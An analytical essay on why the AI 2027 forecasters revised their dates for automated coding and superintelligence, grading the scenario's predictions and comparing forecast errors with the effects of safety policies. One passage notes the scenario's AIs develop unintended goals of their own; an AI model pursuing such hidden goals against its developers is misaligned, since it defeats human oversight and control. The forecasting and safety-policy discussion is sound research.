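The old model assumed that software improvements didn't get harder to find, so doubling research speed would permanently double the growth rate. It also contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could automate coding. New data accounted for little of the change. Time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected, which made the forecast date 0.6 years later.

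Some press coverage, such as 一色's, attributed the later dates to power shortages, slow construction of data centres and limited chip supplies. By the project's own breakdown, however, slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year of the five.

The April 2026 revision relied more on new evidence. The forecasters added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, switched to METR's updated set of tasks, and shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double. But judgement still played a part. Kokotajlo had thought an AC would need an 80% success rate on tasks that take people three years. According to the AI Futures Project, he reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

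The November revision was the most abrupt. Lifland's median date for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, less than three months after his previous forecast. METR had found that Anthropic's models were gaining about 29 points a year on the company's benchmark index, compared with about 15 before October 2025, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI's contribution alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast:

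*1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7*

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out why the model had been wrong but couldn't reach strong conclusions. Their model-based date of February 2027 is based on the few unusual runs that matched METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, these are the wrong runs, and the date is too early. If the speed-up were 1.1 times, the low end of METR's alternative results, AI's contribution would be only about 1.08, and the main reason for the November revision would disappear.

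The November forecast is also closer to the old model's date of January 2027 than to the new model's date of December 2031. The old model contained known mistakes, so it may have been nearly right by accident. But fixing those mistakes seems to have moved the date in the wrong direction, which suggests that the new model underestimated something else. Press coverage showed the direction changing within months. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (April 2026) reported that the AI 2027 forecasters now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032.

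### How accurate was AI 2027?

AI 2027 contained predictions specific enough to grade. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared them with events and found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Some results for 2025 were:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
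| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |

The overall score depends on how the forecasters combine the results. They preferred to average across categories, which gave 58% to 66%, but averaging across individual predictions gave 75%. The grade for time horizons also depends on which forecast progress is compared with. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the project's published curve, which contained an error.

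By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It calculated that an AC would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of that pace, and Kokotajlo estimated early 2028 at 60%. The scenario's predictions about politics and public opinion were less accurate. It had China's government bringing the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project found no sign that this had happened. The scenario's largest error was in how prominent AI would be in public opinion, although the AI Futures Project suspected that the survey it used was a poor measure. These errors matter for a combined forecast because public concern and government decisions largely determine the chance of a slowdown.

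An accurate record for 2025 and 2026 also gives only limited support to the scenario's predictions for 2027. A reader of Second Thoughts argued that AI 2027 combines two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap after that to AI that does most white-collar work. The first could come true without the second. The blog's author said that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it make similar predictions for the period before AI becomes very capable. Lifland replied that evidence distinguishing the two views would appear before then, but worried that it might not be obvious enough to change people's minds.

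A scenario also has to be far more specific than a forecast. Lifland said in *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the project gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the kind of goal that the scenario's AIs develop. He added that any one kind of goal would be unlikely, because an AI's exact goals are hard to predict.

### What outside critics dispute

The measure that matters most for takeoff is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the February grading, it had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace, and Second Thoughts took this as a sign that the scenario was badly behind where it mattered. Kokotajlo and Lifland answered that the score was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025. The speedup had grown at close to the rate they predicted, but from a lower starting point. The essay now includes corrections.

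Nine months later, METR's estimate implied that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of that turnaround was real acceleration, but part probably reflects how hard the contribution is to measure. Lifland called the figure in the February grading an educated guess, because the forecasters couldn't observe the contribution directly.

Second Thoughts also compares AI's economic value with its benchmark scores. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of about $60 billion when the author discussed this with Lifland and Kokotajlo. He thought this was extraordinary for such a young technology but low for AI as capable as the benchmarks imply, perhaps because businesses find it hard to use. Lifland gave these difficulties less weight because revenue was growing so fast.

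Naam thinks the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. Naam also objects to the benchmarks because they mostly contain tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and so leave out much of the messiness of real work.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also found that results depend heavily on the type of task. On programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check, AI's time horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while the post's author had expected it to be four times as long. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it was a third to half as long as on METR's. Unlike Naam, the author didn't think the gap between company tasks and METR's was growing quickly.

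Time horizons are therefore 40 to 60 times shorter on typical company tasks than on easily checked tasks. If time horizons double every four months, AI would reach any given task length on company tasks about two years after reaching it on easily checked ones. A forecaster's choice of tasks can move the date as much as the five-year slowdown moved the median in the weighted example.

### Have other forecasters done better?

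Most other forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own March 2025 forecasts for the end of 2026 were also too low. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that events they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

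This is a reason to be cautious about the Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 for AGI. The date could still be right, because an AI can improve quickly on benchmarks while lacking abilities that AGI needs. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate benchmark progress. In a survey mentioned by Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

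Older models had larger errors. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's biological anchors model got most of its premises right but put AGI about twenty years too late. A single change to a model's structure can also move its date by a decade, as when Davidson added feedback and the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

### Are the revisions larger than the effects of policy?

The table compares forecasters' revisions with the effects of compute, alignment and policy. The comparison is rough because the forecasters revised their dates for automated coding or research, while most of the effects are on the time from AGI to ASI.

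| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 5 years later |
| Lifland's date for the AC, April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier |
| Lifland's date for the SAR, November 2026 | About 3 years earlier |
| Half of experiment compute goes to safety | 4 months later |
| Compute grows twice as fast after AGI | 6 months earlier |
| Capability research limited to 15% of compute | About 1 year later |
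| Compute stops growing at AGI | 22 months later |
| Five-year safety requirement | 44 months later |
| Plan A's international agreement | 10 years later, if it works as intended |

Most effects of national policy are smaller than a typical revision to a forecast. Only a long safety requirement or an international agreement would have an effect clearly larger than the forecasts' errors. If ASI arrived a year later than expected, nobody could tell from the date alone whether a policy had delayed it or the forecast had been wrong.

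A one-year delay still matters, since people could use the extra year whether ASI was otherwise due in 2028 or 2031. But an error in the starting date can also change the length of the delay. For example, a compute freeze at the start of 2027 might delay the AC by one year or by most of a decade, depending on when it was otherwise due. Forecasters should therefore test a policy against several starting dates and report the range.

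### Does the latest forecast go too far?

Zvi thinks the November revisions moved in the right direction but worries that some people are taking them "too far too fast" by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, when he considers it only a realistic possibility. He also thinks many of the revisions correct an earlier failure to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. If so, METR's report moved the dates so far partly because forecasters had ignored months of weaker evidence. Zvi points out that six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, while Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Plan A, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

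Zvi is also cautious because small differences in acceleration become large differences in dates. Suppose, for illustration, that the SAR is 30 points above today's best models on Anthropic's index. At the old rate of 15 points a year, it would take two years to arrive. METR wouldn't be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before, which would cut the wait to between 8 and about 18 months. Further acceleration would shorten these times, and a new bottleneck would lengthen them.

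Zvi therefore wants plans that would work if ASI arrived in 2027 but wouldn't fail if it took longer. The AI Futures Project gives similar advice in its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It compares its forecasts to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though nobody can predict exactly how the war would go. It also recommends avoiding actions that could do serious harm if the forecast turned out to be badly wrong.
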